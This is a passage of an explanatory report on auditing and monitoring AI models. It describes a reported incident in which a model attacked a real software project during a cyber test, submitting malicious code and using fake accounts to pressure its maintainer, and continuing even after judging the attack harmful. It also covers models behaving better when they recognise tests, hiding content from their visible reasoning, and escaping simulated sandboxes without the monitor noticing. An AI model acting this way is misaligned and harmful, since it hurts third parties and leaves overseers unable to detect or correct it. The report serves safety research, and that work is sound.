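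Anthropic has used interventions in this way and described them in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's tests. One problem it wanted to study was that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how researchers looked for signs of this recognition in a Claude Mythos model's activations, then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behavior changed.

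The same audit used gradients to choose which learned features to examine, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the audit's methods. The features came from a sparse autoencoder at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers also added emotion-related directions to the activations. Directions for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and those for negative emotions made them less common, which few people would have guessed from reading transcripts. Anthropic used similar methods for Claude Opus 4.7.

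Researchers studying Claude Opus 4.6 began with written descriptions of its activations, produced by natural language autoencoders. They checked the resulting findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompt, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model did better with the autoencoders than without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

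All of these audits tested situations someone had thought to include. They can show why a model behaved as it did in those cases, but they don't cover situations that users or attackers will create later.

### Investigating an incident

During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to its task. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

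The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it may have attacked because it thought they were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by changing the information the model had. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary that the model works from. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses of outside systems. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

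After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31% (calculated here).

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. Anthropic's experiment on one of its own incidents, described at the start, is also evidence against it. The explicit ban had a large effect, and might have had a larger one if it had been in the user's instructions, where such limits normally appear.

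The cause of the attack is less certain. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model they tested, and every such argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But they had no information about the model's training, and much of their evidence was text the model wrote.

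This kind of investigation takes far less compute than testing every sentence, because the researchers started with a specific hypothesis. Ten versions of the facts with 25 samples each give an R of at most 250, if no continuation takes more compute than the original run (calculated here). UK AISI needed the model's full reasoning and a version of the model with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, but not access to activations.

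The method can fail when a model recognizes that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it was too aware that its surroundings were simulated. In 89% of runs on a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

The incident also exposed a weakness in the second stage of a cascade. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The monitor would then have missed a case that needed a causal explanation.

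In December 2026, UK AISI reported that this kind of monitoring is getting harder because many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

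The Institute also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (calculated here). The Institute tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

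UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Institute researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had reached a similar view in May in *Loss of Oversight* (2026), after interviews with 25 experts. They called methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

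OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes silent problem-solving mainly to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. It attributes models' control over what their reasoning reveals to reinforcement learning and training on model-written text. Developers want most of these changes for other reasons, so they are unlikely to reverse them just to make monitoring easier.

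The cascade would catch fewer bad responses if the text were less informative. If the monitor in the example kept 60% of the bad responses it read instead of 90%, 54 of 100 would reach the third stage, down from 81 (calculated here). Developers could use some of their compute budget to slow this loss. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study published by OpenAI, found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute overall.

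### Full explanations or better detectors

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into explaining models in full, which used to be the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted substantially toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring activations for problems that models don't put into words, and on finding the causes of particular failures. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents and the finding that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems silently.

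Google DeepMind's interpretability team had argued for a pragmatic approach a year earlier. Henry quotes its statement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long reasoning and complex environments. The Gemini probes are an example of the pragmatic approach.

Barez and colleagues argue that we should study mechanisms because safety training and attempts to provoke bad behavior are not robust against a model that behaves well to hide its aims. However, they are not certain that current mechanistic methods would be good enough either. Christiano's program at ARC has the more ambitious goal of explaining every behavior of a network.

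Both sides can cite the break-in at Hugging Face. Henry stresses that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internals during or after the incident. But OpenAI has said that its current monitor of written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In this case, wider use of an existing detector would probably have helped more than a better explanation.

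UK AISI's 100 scenarios are better evidence that looking inside models is useful. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.3% and 0%. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or just better at recognizing tests. More tests of the same kind won't answer that question, but repeating the test with the recognition suppressed might. That would require a targeted intervention but not a full explanation of the model.

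The cascade example gives a rough idea of how much different improvements would help. With a 1% budget, about 7 of its 48 explanations concern bad responses. Halving the compute per explanation would raise that number to about 13, and halving the monitor's false alarms would raise it to about 12 (calculated here). Neither change would catch the ten bad responses that the probe missed. To catch those, developers need probes that detect what a model no longer writes down, and mechanistic research could help by identifying which activations to read.
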